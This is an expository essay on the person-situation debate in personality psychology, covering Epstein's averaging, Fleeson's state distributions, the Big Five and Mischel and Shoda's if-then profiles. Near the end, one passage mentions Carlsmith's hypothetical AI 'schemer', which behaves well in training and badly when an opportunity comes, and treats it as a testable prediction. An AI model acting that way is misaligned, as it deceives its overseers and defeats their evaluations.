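The most common defence of virtue ethics is to reject the first premise. Plato and Aristotle both thought that virtue was rare. Aristotle wrote that most people avoid wrongdoing because of the penalties, not because it is disgraceful. A theory of how a virtuous person would act can be correct even if hardly anyone acts that way, just as a chess manual can be sound even though most people play badly.

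This is a good defence of virtue ethics as a moral theory, but anyone who uses it accepts much of what Doris says about people. If compassion is rare, we are usually wrong to predict ordinary people's actions by assuming they are compassionate. The remaining dispute is over what ordinary people have instead.

Christian Miller, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, thinks most people have mixed traits. These are global, but they combine good and bad dispositions, so they are neither virtues nor vices. For example, a man might be inclined to help anyone in distress and equally inclined to avoid looking foolish. He would often help when alone and hold back when others were around, whether he was at work, on a train or at a party. Doris would describe him as having a collection of separate local traits. If Miller is right, we could predict how this man will behave in a place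 where nobody has observed him, provided we know whether he is likely to feel embarrassed there. With purely local traits, we would have to observe him in each new kind of situation. We can't tell from the experiments which view is right, because each recorded only one act per person.

### Are situations more powerful than traits?

Situationists often treated the low correlations between traits and behaviour as evidence that situations must be powerful. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer checked this by converting the results of some classic experiments into correlations. Funder's W. W. Norton textbook gives their figures:

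| Feature of the situation | Behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a payment for telling a lie | Change of attitude | −.36 |
| Hurry | Helping | −.39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping | −.38 |
| Isolation of the victim | Obedience | .42 |
| Closeness of the authority figure | Obedience | .36 |

The figures for obedience come from Milgram's later experiments, in which he varied how close the victim and the experimenter were to the participant. Even these famous effects are about as large as the correlations of .30 or .40 that critics considered the limit for traits, and they are unusually strong for social psychology. Richard, Bond and Stokes-Zoota found an average correlation of .21 across the field, with a standard deviation of .15, so about two thirds of effects fall between .06 and .36.

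A trait and a situation can both have weak effects, because the situation does not explain all the variance that the trait leaves unexplained. Suppose a trait correlates .30 with behaviour, and a feature of the situation that is unrelated to the trait correlates .20. The trait accounts for 9 per cent of the variance and the situation for 4 per cent. Crediting the situation with the other 91 per cent would overstate its measured effect more than twentyfold.

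Funder and Ozer's table also doesn't show that traits and situations are equally important, because experimenters choose which situations to compare. Using the head counts from the seminary, the correlation between hurry and helping is only about −.15 if we compare the students who had time to spare with those for whom the assistant was ready, but about −.55 if we compare the first group with those who were late. A stronger contrast would produce a larger correlation. For example, nearly everybody leaves a cinema that is on fire and stays in one that isn't, so the correlation between fire and leaving is close to 1. Correlations with traits likewise depend on who takes part, and 40 students at one seminary are probably more alike than 40 people chosen at random. Whether people or situations matter more therefore depends on which people and which situations we compare.

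Doris replies to Funder and Ozer that neither he nor any situationist he knows claims that situations correlate with behaviour at close to 1. That is a fair correction, but he also includes in situationism the claim that differences in behaviour across a population are due more to situations than to people's dispositions, and an average effect of .21 doesn't support that. His argument about compassion doesn't depend on this claim, because people could be too inconsistent to count as compassionate even if no single feature of the situation explains much of what they do.

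### Do people see too much character in others?

If global traits are rare, situationists have to explain why nearly everybody believes in them. Their usual answer is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character and overlook their circumstances. Lee Ross and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in 1977. They randomly assigned some participants to write difficult quiz questions about anything they happened to know, and others to answer them. Observers still rated the questioners as more intelligent than the contestants.

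According to Westra, researchers have replicated this basic effect dozens of times, although people in some East Asian populations appear less prone to it. Other studies show that people judge character on very little evidence, forming impressions of trustworthiness and dominance from a face they have seen for a tenth of a second.

The forecast for Milgram's experiment is not a clear example of the error, though some people regard it as one. The students predicted how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave, and knew nothing about the character of any of them. They misjudged the situation, because they badly underestimated how many people would obey, but they could have made the same mistake without believing in traits.

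Even if people reliably make this error in the laboratory, they may still judge people they know accurately. Funder argues that since traits affect behaviour about as much as situations do, noticing them can't be fundamentally mistaken. This isn't quite enough, because people could still be poor judges of real traits. Westra separates the two issues and defends ordinary judgement directly. He compares the error to the failure of eyesight in the dark, which gives us no reason to distrust our eyes in daylight. The observers of the quiz saw only one game, in which one side had all the advantages. Someone who has known both players for years is in a much better position to judge them, and Westra thinks such judgements are generally reliable.

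But if that person has only ever met the questioner at quizzes, even ten years may not correct the mistake.

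## How much do broad traits predict once behaviour is averaged?

Seymour Epstein, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts, answered Mischel by comparing a single act to a single question in a school test. A child who is good at arithmetic sometimes gets an easy sum wrong, and a weak one sometimes guesses a hard sum correctly, so teachers set thirty sums and add up the marks. Results on any two sums can correlate weakly even when children differ in ability. Epstein thought psychologists had overlooked this when they relied on correlations between single acts to study honesty and sociability.

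Epstein concluded that single acts are too unreliable and too narrow to measure a broad trait. A boy may copy in Monday's arithmetic test only because he can see his neighbour's paper, or because he is bad at arithmetic. Averaging his behaviour over twenty arithmetic tests evens out the luck, but not the effect of being bad at arithmetic, which is present in all twenty. To even that out as well, a researcher has to watch him in other situations.

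### Epstein's daily records

In 1979 Epstein published four studies under the subtitle "On Predicting Most of the People Much of the Time". Students recorded what they felt and did each day for several weeks, and Epstein also used observers' ratings and counts of things such as telephone calls. He correlated odd days with even days, first using one day of each and then averaging over more and more days. Correlations between single days were mostly below .30, but many were above .80 when each average covered about 14 days.

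*Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* reports that Epstein found this increase in several kinds of response. It also reports that James Jaccard had already shown in 1974 that averages of behaviour are much more predictable than single acts.

But Epstein's odd and even days came from the same few weeks, so a student who was miserable all month because of a broken engagement would look miserable in both halves. The students also had mostly the same classes, friends and rooms on odd and even days. High correlations between the two halves therefore show that a student's behaviour has a stable average in their ordinary life, but not that the average would stay the same if their circumstances changed.

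### The arithmetic of averaging

A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown independently derived for mental tests in 1910 predicts the rise that Epstein found. Suppose a researcher scores each act in standard deviations from the group's average, so that each act has a variance of 1, and that any two acts correlate at r. If she adds up k acts for each person, the variance of the totals is k + k(k − 1)r, the sum of k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) covariances of r.

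She then adds up k other acts by the same people. Each act in the first total pairs with each act in the second, so there are k² pairs, each with a covariance of r, and the covariance between the two totals is k²r. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Because the totals have equal variances, that product is just the variance of either one:

r_k = k²r / (k + k(k − 1)r) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

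Dividing both totals by k turns them into averages without changing the correlation. The formula works because whatever the acts have in common adds up in every total, while the rest partly cancels out. It applies to anything researchers can score repeatedly, including the runs of an AI agent.

Let r be the correlation between two single acts, and r_k the correlation between two averages of k acts each. The covariance between a total of k standardised acts and one new act is kr, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of √(r × r_k). Since r_k can't exceed 1, this correlation can't exceed √r, however many acts are averaged. The limit exists because averaging reduces chance variation in the measure of a person's past behaviour but not in the new act.

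Newcomb's average correlation of .14 at the summer camp gives these results:

| Acts in each average | Correlation with an average of as many other acts | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .14 | .14 |
| 5 | .45 | .25 |
| 10 | .62 | .29 |
| 25 | .80 | .335 |
| 100 | .94 | .36 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .37 |

Suppose a counsellor at a large camp averages 25 acts by each boy and uses the averages to divide the boys into a more outgoing half and a less outgoing half. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 80 boys in 100 will be in the same half when she averages another 25 acts. If she uses the first 25 acts to predict which half a boy will be in on one new act, she will be right about 61 times in 100. Even after watching the boys for years, she would be right only about 62 times in 100.

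Both camps could claim this result without disputing each other's arithmetic. Defenders of traits could point to the .80, which is as high as the correlation between two versions of many respectable tests, and say that Newcomb gave up on personality because he hadn't added up his own data. Situationists could reply that the .335 and its ceiling of .37 lie within the range of .30 to .40 that Mischel and Nisbett had given as the limit. All three figures come from the same correlation of .14.

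Whether to use the correlation for single acts or for averaged behaviour depends on the purpose of the prediction. Funder argues in his W. W. Norton textbook that someone choosing a roommate or an employee mostly needs to know how that person will act over the long run, and that people usually mean this when they call somebody friendly or conscientious. He is probably right about roommates. But a shopkeeper who leaves a boy alone with the till for one afternoon needs to know how he will act that afternoon, and Mischel's clinicians needed similarly specific predictions to make decisions about particular patients. Averaging also does little to support virtue ethics. A person who stops for one stranger in ten still walks past the other nine, even if a year of observation establishes that rate very accurately.

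### Occasions and situations

Mischel and Peake accepted that averaging improves reliability, but they thought Epstein had used it to address a point nobody disputed. Mischel doubted that people behave consistently from one kind of situation to another, and averaging over days doesn't test that. In the Carleton study, cross-situational consistency was .13 even after averaging.

Epstein's answer was to average over situations as well. On his view, a correlation of .13 between two behaviours is like a correlation between two test questions, which nobody should expect to agree closely. The nineteen Carleton measures had an average correlation of .13. By the formula, if a researcher had averaged all nineteen for each student, and then averaged nineteen other conscientious behaviours of the same general sort, the two averages would have correlated at about .74. The average of the first nineteen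 would have correlated at about .31 with any one of the others.

That is a good answer to the claim that low correlations rule out a broad trait, but a high correlation between averages doesn't prove that there is one. Suppose researchers record 24 acts by each child, six each of copying, lying, stealing and breaking promises. Acts of the same kind correlate at .40, and acts of different kinds don't correlate at all, so these children have four local traits and no general dishonesty. An average of all 24 acts would still correlate at .80 with an average of 24 more in the same mixture. Researchers who saw only the two averages might well conclude that they had found a general trait of dishonesty, but the average would not predict a fifth kind of dishonesty that was unrelated to the other four.

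To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at the correlations between kinds of behaviour before averaging them. Hartshorne and May's .23 and the Carleton figure of .13 are low but above zero, which fits a weak general tendency better than a set of entirely separate ones. It would also fit a partial overlap, in which only some kinds of behaviour go together. Epstein himself warned that inappropriate averaging loses information and can make a measure less reliable and less valid.

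Epstein applied the same argument to experiments. Averaging can even out the peculiarities of particular stimuli, situations and judges as well as those of particular days, and he thought that experiments without such averaging would often fail to replicate, however statistically significant their results. He made an exception for events so involving that their effects outweigh anything peculiar to the situation. Isen and Levin averaged over many callers, but they tested only one kind of good luck and one way of being helpful, so Epstein would have expected the trouble others had in reproducing their result. Milgram's shock experiment is a more plausible candidate for the exception.

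### Traits as distributions

Epstein had relied largely on one record a day. From the late 1990s William Fleeson used experience sampling, in which participants use a small device to report several times a day on what they are doing at that moment. His participants rated from 1 to 7 how well words for five broad traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness, described their current behaviour. Psychologists call this momentary level of a trait a state. For example, a shy person telling a loud story at dinner is in a fairly extraverted state.

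*Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (Fleeson, 2001) reports three studies of this kind, each lasting two to three weeks, in which the typical participant regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. One person's states varied more than averages varied between people, and as much as the same person's moods. We could therefore seldom have told two participants apart from a single hour's ratings. Yet Fleeson reports that people's average levels in one week typically correlated at around .9 with their averages in another, among the highest correlations in psychology.

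Two hypothetical students show how a trait can predict average behaviour better than behaviour at a single moment. The quieter student averages 3.6 on extraversion and the livelier one 4.6, and each varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. If we pick a random moment from each student's week, the quieter one will be acting more extraverted about a quarter of the time. If we compare their averages over 35 independent reports each, or five a day for a week, the livelier student will almost always have the higher average.

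Much of the .9 correlation results from averaging, so the figure can make people seem more fixed than they are. With 35 reports a week, by the Spearman-Brown formula, a correlation of only .20 between single reports becomes .90 between weekly averages. Fleeson's empirical finding was that the correlation between single reports was above zero and lasted from one week to the next, at least over a few weeks.

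The averages are less stable over longer periods. *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions* followed pupils over three school years. Their averaged emotions correlated between .41 and .56 one year apart, and between .33 and .45 two years apart. Emotions at school may change faster than extraversion, and pupils get new teachers every year, but Fleeson's correlation of .9 still shouldn't be assumed to hold over decades.

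Fleeson concluded that a trait is best described as a whole distribution of states. Two people with the same average can differ in how much they vary around it, and the amount of variation was also a stable characteristic. Some of the variation depended on circumstances. Participants' extraversion changed with the time of day and the number of other people present, and it changed more in some participants than in others. A person's average doesn't capture this, so Fleeson thought psychologists also needed concepts that include the situation.

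A distribution of states describes what someone does without explaining it. *Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) therefore divides each trait into a descriptive part, the distribution, and an explanatory part, the mental processes that produce the states. These processes include how someone interprets a situation and what she wants from it. A student may be extraverted on average because she enjoys attention, but quiet in seminars because she doesn't expect to enjoy it there. The theory proposes that such processes underlie traits but leaves psychologists to identify which ones.

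Studies differ on how much of the variation lies within people. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* found a more even split than Fleeson did, with differences between people accounting for 48 per cent of the variance in momentary extraversion, 58 per cent in momentary agreeableness, and shares in between for the other traits. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, cite an analysis of Reddit posts in which 72 to 74 per cent of the variance lay within people, though this share includes measurement error.

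### Questionnaires and averages

Fleeson's .9 is the correlation between behaviour in one week and behaviour in another. Psychologists seldom have a week of someone's reports, so they usually rely on a questionnaire, which predicts behaviour less well. According to *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life*, questionnaire scores for extraversion typically correlate at only .21 with a single momentary report of it, at the bottom of Mischel's range.

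Averaging the reports also strengthens their correlation with the questionnaire, up to a limit. If single reports correlate at .20 with one another and at .21 with the questionnaire, the average of a very large number of reports would correlate with the questionnaire at .21/√.20, or about .47. This agrees quite well with Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher's 2009 analysis of fifteen experience-sampling studies, in which questionnaire scores correlated with average behaviour at about .42 to .56 across the five traits.

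Single studies vary a good deal around those figures. In *Trait agreeableness moderates the relationship between induced state agreeableness and feeling states*, which had 74 participants, trait scores correlated with averaged states at .44 for conscientiousness but only .18 for agreeableness, which was not statistically significant. A sample of that size is too small to distinguish a correlation of .18 from zero or from .35, so this is weak evidence that agreeableness is harder to predict.

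Anyone who quotes these correlations should name both the predictor and the outcome. Questionnaire scores correlate at a little over .20 with behaviour at a single moment and at around .50 with behaviour averaged over many moments. Only a comparable average of past behaviour correlates with another average at close to .90.

### The Big Five

The five traits Fleeson used are the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (Fleeson calls openness intellect, and scores neuroticism in reverse, as emotional stability). Psychologists identified them by starting with the dictionary. They reasoned that people invent words for differences that matter to them, so a language should contain a fairly complete list of the important traits. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert counted 17,953 English words that describe people.

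Later researchers shortened the list, mostly by removing rare words and near-synonyms, and asked people to rate themselves or others on the remaining words. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of dimensions that can account for the correlations between many ratings. If people rated as talkative also tend to be rated as bold and energetic, for example, one dimension can replace all three words. *A multivariate analysis of the relationships among the Big Five personality traits* traces the five-dimension solution from Donald Fiske through Warren Norman and Lewis Goldberg to Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, whose questionnaires made it standard.

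The method identifies which descriptions go together, which isn't quite the same as identifying which behaviours do. Norman and Passini got the same five groups when students rated people they had never spoken to. So finding the five dimensions repeatedly in ratings is poor evidence that behaviour divides up in the same way. The better argument for them is that they predict things outside the questionnaire.

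In 2007 Brent Roberts and colleagues reviewed how well personality traits predict death, divorce and success at work, using only studies that measured personality first and then followed people over time. Traits predicted all three outcomes about as well as intelligence and socioeconomic status did. Conscientious people were less likely to die during the studies, with a correlation of about .09, compared with .06 for intelligence and .02 for socioeconomic status. For divorce, the correlations with neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness were between about .13 and .18 in size.

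These correlations are lower than the personality coefficient that started the debate. Roberts and colleagues replied, as Rosenthal had about aspirin, that effects of this size matter when the outcome is death and the population is large. The correlations are also less disappointing than they look, because a death or a divorce depends only partly on a person's own behaviour. The thousands of small acts that contribute to it average out, much as the days did in Epstein's work, but averaging does not remove the effects of genes, accidents and other people's behaviour.

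Findings in a review may still be flukes, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. In 2019, Christopher Soto retested 78 published links between the Big Five and life outcomes, using new samples with a median of about 1,500 people and analyses he had registered in advance. He found a statistically significant result in the expected direction in 87 per cent of the tests, and the effects were typically 77 per cent as strong as the originals. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration had obtained significant results in only 36 per cent of its attempts to replicate 100 studies from three psychology journals. The comparison somewhat favours Soto, since he chose links that reviewers already considered well established and used much larger samples. Even so, his results make it very unlikely that the predictive record of the Big Five is mainly a product of selective publication.

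More recent reviews cover very large numbers of people and reach similar conclusions. *Personality, capability, and context*, a review of thirty years of research on the Big Five, includes a synthesis of more than fifty meta-analyses that found consistent links between the traits and performance. In a synthesis of similar scale, Ethan Zell and Tara Lesick found an average correlation of .19 between conscientiousness and performance after correcting for measurement error. The correlation was higher for academic performance than for job performance. Conscientiousness therefore predicts performance, but only weakly for any one person.

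*Big Five personality traits and voting* pools the original data from thirteen studies with an average of 3,158 participants each. Voting is closer to the single acts that Mischel had in mind. Most of the studies used either one or two questions per trait or eight to ten. The Spearman-Brown formula applies to questions just as it does to acts, so a two-question score for conscientiousness is likely to be noisy and to understate how well the trait predicts voting. Roughly half the studies measured whether people intended to vote, and stating an intention takes less effort than voting.

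### Ratings and observed acts

Most of the evidence for broad traits consists of people's judgements about themselves or one another. Soto's participants mostly reported both their own traits and their own life outcomes, so Mischel's caution about comparing two questionnaires applies to those results. People who think well of themselves may report that they are conscientious and that they are doing well at work, so the two answers can correlate even if both are wrong.

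Experience sampling removes one source of error, because participants don't have to remember how they behaved last month, but they still describe themselves in trait terms. *Personality Reported*, a preprint by Shchebetenko, argues that someone who reports having been extraverted at a party is making a judgement about himself, so a hundred such reports give a distribution of judgements. To measure acts, a researcher would have to count how often the person started a conversation or approached a stranger. The two distributions probably correspond to some extent, but Shchebetenko points out that researchers have to check this with something other than more self-ratings.

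His argument also affects what we can conclude from the five dimensions. If a researcher asks participants at each moment how talkative, bold and energetic they are, and adds up the answers as "extraversion", she assumes before collecting any data that the three belong together. She could test that assumption by recording speaking turns, movements and response times separately.

People's averages might also be stable because they keep returning to the same situations. A student may be equally outgoing in October and November because he goes to the same parties. In 2015 Fleeson and Mary Kate Law tested this by having observers rate participants' behaviour during a series of standard activities in the laboratory. Averages were still highly stable, and behaviour still varied a great deal from moment to moment. Repeated situations or flattering self-reports are therefore unlikely to explain most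 of Fleeson's earlier results. But the observers also rated people in trait terms, so the study only partly answers Shchebetenko's objection.

When psychologists observe people directly, they find that consistency depends on the type of behaviour. Funder reports in his W. W. Norton textbook that expressive behaviour, such as how loudly someone talks or how much they gesture, tends to be consistent across situations, while behaviour aimed at a goal, such as trying to impress somebody, depends more on the situation. We would expect this if people adapt their methods to their circumstances. A man who wants to impress both his employer and his grandmother may have to boast to one and be modest with the other. If a researcher averaged his boasting over the two situations, the result would be a moderate score that didn't show he had the same goal in both.

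*Latent human traits in the language of social media* derives traits from the words in millions of messages by tens of thousands of users, because questionnaires capture behaviour only indirectly and people answer them with systematic biases. The messages are actual behaviour, but they come from only one kind of setting, and people often write them with an audience in mind.

The studies of mortality are harder to explain as an effect of self-description. Participants rated themselves, or others rated them, years before the outcome, and the deaths came from official records. A correlation of .09 is small, but it could not have arisen because the same person reported both the trait and the outcome, so the ratings contain real information about people. The correlation doesn't show whether that information concerns a broad tendency to be conscientious or a few narrower habits that count towards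 the score, such as not smoking and taking one's medicine.

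## Can behaviour that varies with the situation still be consistent?

Averaging a child's behaviour over many situations hides which of them bring it out. Suppose that observers score four children for aggression, once when other children tease them and once when an adult warns them, and get the same scores every week:

| Child | Teased by peers | Warned by adults | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 8 | 8 |
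| Ben | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Carl | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Dora | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The scores in each situation average 5, and every score is 3 points above or below that. Multiplying each child's two deviations gives 9, −9, −9 and 9, which add up to zero, so the correlation between the situations is zero and aggression has no cross-situational consistency in this group. Yet its temporal stability is perfect, and anyone who knows the child and the situation can predict the score exactly.

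The averages describe Ann and Dora well, but Ben and Carl share an average of 5, which neither ever scores. Each man has an if-then profile, a stable pattern of doing one thing in one kind of situation and another thing in another. Mischel describes a similar pair who are equally aggressive on average. One is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly to those who have power over him, and the other does the reverse. Mischel thinks patterns like these are clues to people's motives, and that psychologists lose the clues when they average behaviour across situations. Doris would say that Ben has a local trait. Mischel would add that Ben's reactions to teasing and to warnings come from the same underlying personality.

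### Interactionism and the division of variance

Interactionism became popular in the 1970s as a way out of the debate over whether people or situations matter more. According to Krahe's *Personality and Social Psychology*, its main assumptions are that people and situations continually influence each other, that people act intentionally, and that their thoughts, their motives and what a situation means to them all matter.

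"Interaction" has two meanings here. In statistics, it is the part of the scores that each person's average and each situation's average don't account for. Ben's average is 5, and so is the average for each situation, so we would expect him to score 5 both when teased and when warned. The interaction is the difference between that and his actual scores, which are 3 higher when he is teased and 3 lower when he is warned. Over the whole table, the scores have a variance of 9. Differences between the children's averages account for half of it, 4.5, and the interaction accounts for the other half, because the two situations have the same average.

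The other meaning of interaction is a reciprocal process, in which behaviour and situation affect each other. If Ben shouts when other children tease him, they may tease him more, so his behaviour changes the situation he reacts to next. Krahe notes that interactionists considered this process more central to their theory, but that the great majority of their studies measured statistical interaction because they lacked methods for studying the reciprocal kind.

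Many of those studies used questionnaires about people's reactions to particular situations. In one questionnaire, by Norman Endler and Marilyn Okada, people consider four general situations, such as being about to encounter physical harm, and rate on a five-point scale how much they show each of nine reactions, including perspiring and feeling tense. Researchers can then calculate how much of the variance in the ratings comes from people, from situations and from the interaction between them.

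In 1973 Kenneth Bowers averaged the results of eleven studies of this general sort. People accounted for about 13 per cent of the variance, situations for about 10 per cent, and the interaction between them for about 21 per cent. This was a problem for both trait psychologists and situationists, and Bowers offered interactionism as an alternative. But together, the three left more than half the variance unexplained, and the figures depend heavily on who took part and what the researchers asked about.

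Adrian Furnham and Jos Jaspars made this objection in 1983, pointing out that researchers can raise or lower any of the shares by choosing people, situations or reactions that are very alike or very different. In the example of the four children, the children account for all of the variance if we study only Ann and Dora, and the interaction accounts for all of it if we study only Ben and Carl. If we keep all four but replace the warnings with a film during which nobody is aggressive, so that everyone scores 0, the situations account for 58 per cent and the children and the interaction for 21 per cent each, even though the children haven't changed. Bowers's averages describe the studies he collected and don't measure how much of human behaviour in general comes from interaction.

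The interaction can also include chance. Krahe describes a 1983 study by Lynn Miller and colleagues of how much people tell each other about themselves. On intimate topics, a person's general openness accounted for 14 per cent of the variance and the partner's general ability to draw people out for 1 per cent. The remaining 86 per cent (figures are rounded) was attributed to the particular pairing, but that share also contained all the measurement error. To separate the effect of the pairing from error, researchers have to observe the same person repeatedly in the same kind of situation and check whether the departures from the average recur.

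### The Wediko study

Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright did this at Wediko, a residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13 with behaviour problems, particularly aggression and poor self-control. Over six weeks, observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. The researchers published the main results in 1994, and Mischel and Shoda used them as the evidence for a new theory in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995).

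Newcomb and Hartshorne and May had classified situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or an arithmetic test. Even a very stable habit tied to the woodworking class tells us little about what a child will do anywhere else. The Wediko researchers wanted situations that could occur anywhere in the camp and that mattered to the children. They asked children and staff to say everything they knew about particular children, and noted the conditions that people added without prompting, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Most of these conditions varied in two ways, in whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and in whether the other person was a child or an adult. From them the researchers chose five situations:

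- another child teased, provoked or threatened the child;
- an adult warned the child;
- an adult punished the child with "time out" from the group's activity;
- another child approached in a friendly way;
- an adult praised the child.

The researchers scored each child's behaviour in each situation as the number of standard deviations above or below the camp average for that situation. This removes any effect the situation has on all the children. If they all swear more when teased than when praised, that shared difference disappears from the scores. The researchers then divided each child's encounters into two sets, used each set to create a profile of the child's behaviour across the five situations, and correlated the two profiles.

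One boy or girl, Child 9, was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression when an adult gave a warning, but below average when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive, compared with the others, when another child was friendly, and not particularly aggressive after a warning. The correlation between the two profiles was .89 for Child 9 and .49 for Child 28. The averages over all the children were lower:

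| Behaviour | Stability over all five situations | Stability over the three unpleasant ones |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 (not significant) |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 (not significant) |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | .32 |

Physical aggression has no figure for the five situations because only one child all summer was physically aggressive after an adult's praise.

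If children differed only in their average level of aggression, and everything else were noise, these correlations should average zero. They don't, so real children do differ in the way Ben and Carl do in the worked example. The figures for the three unpleasant situations also suggest that some children reliably distinguish between being teased and being told off, rather than just reacting to unpleasantness in general.

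The .47 and Newcomb's .14 measure different things, so they don't show that profiles are more than three times as consistent as traits. Newcomb's correlation measures how far the same boys score highest in two situations, while the Wediko correlation measures how far one child's high and low points occur in the same situations on two occasions. A child's average level has no effect on the Wediko figure, so the profile adds information to the average rather than replacing it.

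The stability is at most moderate. By the Spearman-Brown formula, doubling the number of encounters in each set would raise .47 to about .64 and .19 to about .32, so a good part of the instability in verbal aggression may be noise. Each child's correlation is also very imprecise because it is calculated from five points, or three for the unpleasant situations. With only two situations, it would always be 1 or −1, or impossible to calculate for a child like Ann whose profile is flat. The averages over many children are therefore much more trustworthy than the .89 for Child 9.

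The children also spent the whole six weeks with the same counsellors and companions. If one strict counsellor gave most of Child 9's warnings, the profile might reflect that child's dislike of the counsellor and disappear the next summer. These children were also at the camp because of their aggression, which is the behaviour with the most stable profiles. Researchers have found reasonably stable profiles in other groups too, including the coaches of children's baseball teams, as Ronald Smith, Shoda and colleagues reported in 2009. Still, there is only a modest number of studies, each with its own list of situations, and the evidence for stable profiles is much weaker than the evidence that average levels of behaviour are stable.

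### The cognitive-affective system

Mischel and Shoda proposed that each person has a stable network of thoughts and feelings, which they called the cognitive-affective personality system. It contains five kinds of unit: ways of interpreting events, expectations and beliefs, feelings, goals and values, and skills and plans for acting. Units can excite or inhibit one another. People differ in how easily each unit becomes active and, more importantly for this theory, in which units affect one another.

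One of Mischel and Shoda's examples is an adolescent in a cafeteria queue on whom somebody spills milk. With some details added, the process might go like this:

1. He notices some features of the situation, perhaps the milk on his shirt and someone laughing, and misses others, such as the other boy's embarrassment.
2. He interprets what he has noticed as teasing.
3. This interpretation makes him angry and makes him expect more of the same. It also activates a goal, not to look weak, and suppresses the thought that it was an accident.
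4. The anger makes him look for further signs of hostility, which strengthens the interpretation.
5. The active goals, feelings and expectations bring up possible responses. He can only choose from what he knows how to do, so if he has never learned to turn an insult into a joke, he is more likely to shout.
6. He shouts, the other boy shouts back, and he now has a new situation to interpret.

If an adult tells the same boy to hurry up, the boy may notice no hostility and apologise politely. His network is the same, but different parts of it are active. On this account, his personality produces the variation in his behaviour. Mischel and Shoda compare averaging behaviour to studying climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would never understand the processes that produce tomorrow's weather.

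Mischel and Shoda simulated 100 people on a computer to show that a network like this could produce the patterns they had found. Each simulated person had a different set of connections, and all of them faced the same 15 situations. The average stability of their profiles was .66, and 90 of the 100 had a stability above .20. Some also showed more of the behaviour than others on average, which made the correlations between situations positive. The program contained no unit for a general tendency to behave that way, so these differences in average level came entirely from the connections.

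The simulation is good evidence that stable averages don't require a matching part inside the person, but it isn't evidence that real people work like this. Mischel and Shoda acknowledge that the .66 depends on how much randomness they put in, and that other rules for combining the units give much the same results. Many different networks would therefore fit the Wediko profiles equally well, and we can't infer from the profiles which connections a particular child has. The units are also psychological descriptions, and the theory doesn't assign each one its own place in the brain.

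A goal in this network affects behaviour only when something activates it, and always in combination with beliefs, feelings and skills. This is closer to what Carlsmith calls messy goal-directedness than to his goal slot, though Mischel and Shoda were writing only about people.

People seem to infer goals from if-then profiles. In *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception*, Mendoza-Denton and Mischel report an experiment in which participants used a person's stable profile to infer that person's motives. Their judgements of the person's traits then depended on the motives they had inferred. If a man is charming to his superiors and rude to waiters, most of us would call him ambitious or a snob, not moderately friendly. That is probably a sensible inference, but the experiment concerns how people make such judgements and doesn't establish that they are right.

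### Profiles that fit anything

The theory's greatest weakness is that a profile can have any number of conditions. Suppose that Ben's outbursts are random, and that an observer notes ten yes-or-no details each time someone teases him, such as whether it was before lunch and whether his sister was there. Ten such details can combine in 1,024 ways, so hardly any combination will occur twice. The observer can therefore write a rule for every outburst ("if teased before lunch, by an older boy, with his sister present, then he shouts") and account for the whole summer without error, but the rules would not help predict his outbursts the following week.

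The Wediko study largely avoided this, because the researchers took their five situations from preliminary work and tested each profile against a separate set of encounters. But the stability coefficients apply only to new encounters of the same five kinds. They can't be used to predict how Child 9 would behave in a sixth kind of situation, and a theory of personality has to make that kind of prediction to be more useful than a list of habits.

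Lee Cronbach, a psychologist who had called for research on interactions in the 1950s, came to doubt that they were stable. Cronbach (1975) discusses a finding by George Domino that students learned better when the teaching suited their own style of learning. Several other researchers had found something similar, but Lewis Goldberg, in a large experiment, found such an interaction in only one of two courses. An interaction between student and teaching method may itself depend on the subject being taught, and that dependence may vary with some further factor. Cronbach compared the search for interactions to entering a hall of mirrors. An interaction is also a difference between differences, so it takes more data to estimate than an average does, and chance results are more common in small studies.

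Anyone who wants to use a profile to predict behaviour should therefore name a small number of conditions beforehand. The same applies to Carlsmith's schemer, whose if-then profile is to behave well in training and badly when an opportunity comes. This profile predicts something only if whoever proposes it says in advance what would count as an opportunity. Otherwise any good behaviour can be explained by saying that the system was still waiting for one.

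### Which situations are alike?

To predict behaviour in a new situation, we need to know which familiar situation it resembles. Psychologists have made much less progress in classifying situations than in classifying traits. Saucier, Bel-Bahar and Fernandez (2007) argue that the lack of an agreed classification of situations holds back the understanding of personality.

*Assessing Persons, Situations and Behavior* (Sherman, 2011) describes several attempts to classify situations. Guus Van Heck collected words that could complete the phrase "being confronted with a ... situation" and reduced them to ten categories, including conflict, sport and trading. Two other researchers used a similar phrase and reduced 1,039 words to four dimensions. Harold Kelley and colleagues compiled an atlas of 20 situations, but all of them involve other people, so it excludes activities such as writing an essay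 alone. Collecting words from the dictionary had worked well for traits, but for situations different researchers got very different lists. Sherman's main complaint is that none of the lists came with a practical way to measure how similar two situations are.

Mischel's argument can also become circular. He says that we should expect similar behaviour only in situations that have an equivalent meaning for the person. If our only evidence that two situations are equivalent is that the person behaves similarly in them, this claim is true by definition. To test it, we need a measure of the situations' similarity that doesn't depend on the behaviour.

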